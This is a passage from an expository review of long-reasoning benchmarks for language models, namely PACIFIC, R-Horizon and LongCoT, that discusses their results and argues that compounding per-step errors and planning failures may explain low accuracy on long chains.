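A generator picks the operations and computes the answers, and the designer sets the number of operations and the approximate length of the final result. Dreyfuss and colleagues tested six models on chains of 3 to 15 operations written in Python, Java or C++. The models had to work out the result without running the code. Accuracy fell as chains got longer, and fell further when the results were longer. At the hardest setting, one model completed 28% of the chains and almost all the others completed none.

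Dreyfuss and colleagues think that combining operations creates a special difficulty. They note that Claude 4 Sonnet got more than 65% of single operations right but none of the hardest chains. Errors accumulating over a chain could explain this on their own. If errors were independent, a model with 65% accuracy per operation would get 0.2% of 15-operation chains right, and one with 80% accuracy would get fewer than 4% right.

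PACIFIC keeps the fresh items, exact grading and known number of steps, but its steps are not equally difficult. The models found the next perfect square correctly about 85% of the time but did much worse at shifting letters back, so two chains of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. Some operations also test knowledge, such as naming the chemical element with a given atomic number. Formatting also affected the scores, and most of gpt-oss-120b's errors came from not following the required answer format.

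That model nevertheless came first of the six on PACIFIC, although it was only fourth among them on the public LMArena rankings for instruction following and coding. Qwen3-235B led both rankings but came fourth on PACIFIC. Dreyfuss and colleagues take this as evidence that PACIFIC measures a distinct ability. Across the six models, the rank correlations of PACIFIC scores are about 0.26 with instruction following and 0.09 with coding, but six models are far too few to show whether the true relationship is weak or strong.

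*R-Horizon* makes a similar compromise by joining existing problems so that they depend on one another. The number of joined problems gives a rough step count, although each problem may itself take many steps.

*LongCoT* is less like a rule-application test. Experts designed its 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Each has a short prompt and a checkable answer, but solving it takes many connected steps and tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens of reasoning. When the benchmark came out, GPT-5.2 solved 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1%, but both models are now several generations old.

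The designers say that frontier models can manage each step separately, so failures must come from the length of the reasoning. This keeps an important feature of the running sum, in which short items are easy and long ones are hard. But a model that can manage a step may not get it right nearly every time. If a problem has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 98% of the time, it will solve the whole problem only about 13% of the time, even if length adds no other difficulty. The model also has to decide which step comes next, so a wrong answer may come from poor planning. To separate these causes, a tester would need the model's accuracy on single steps and a version of each problem that supplies the plan.
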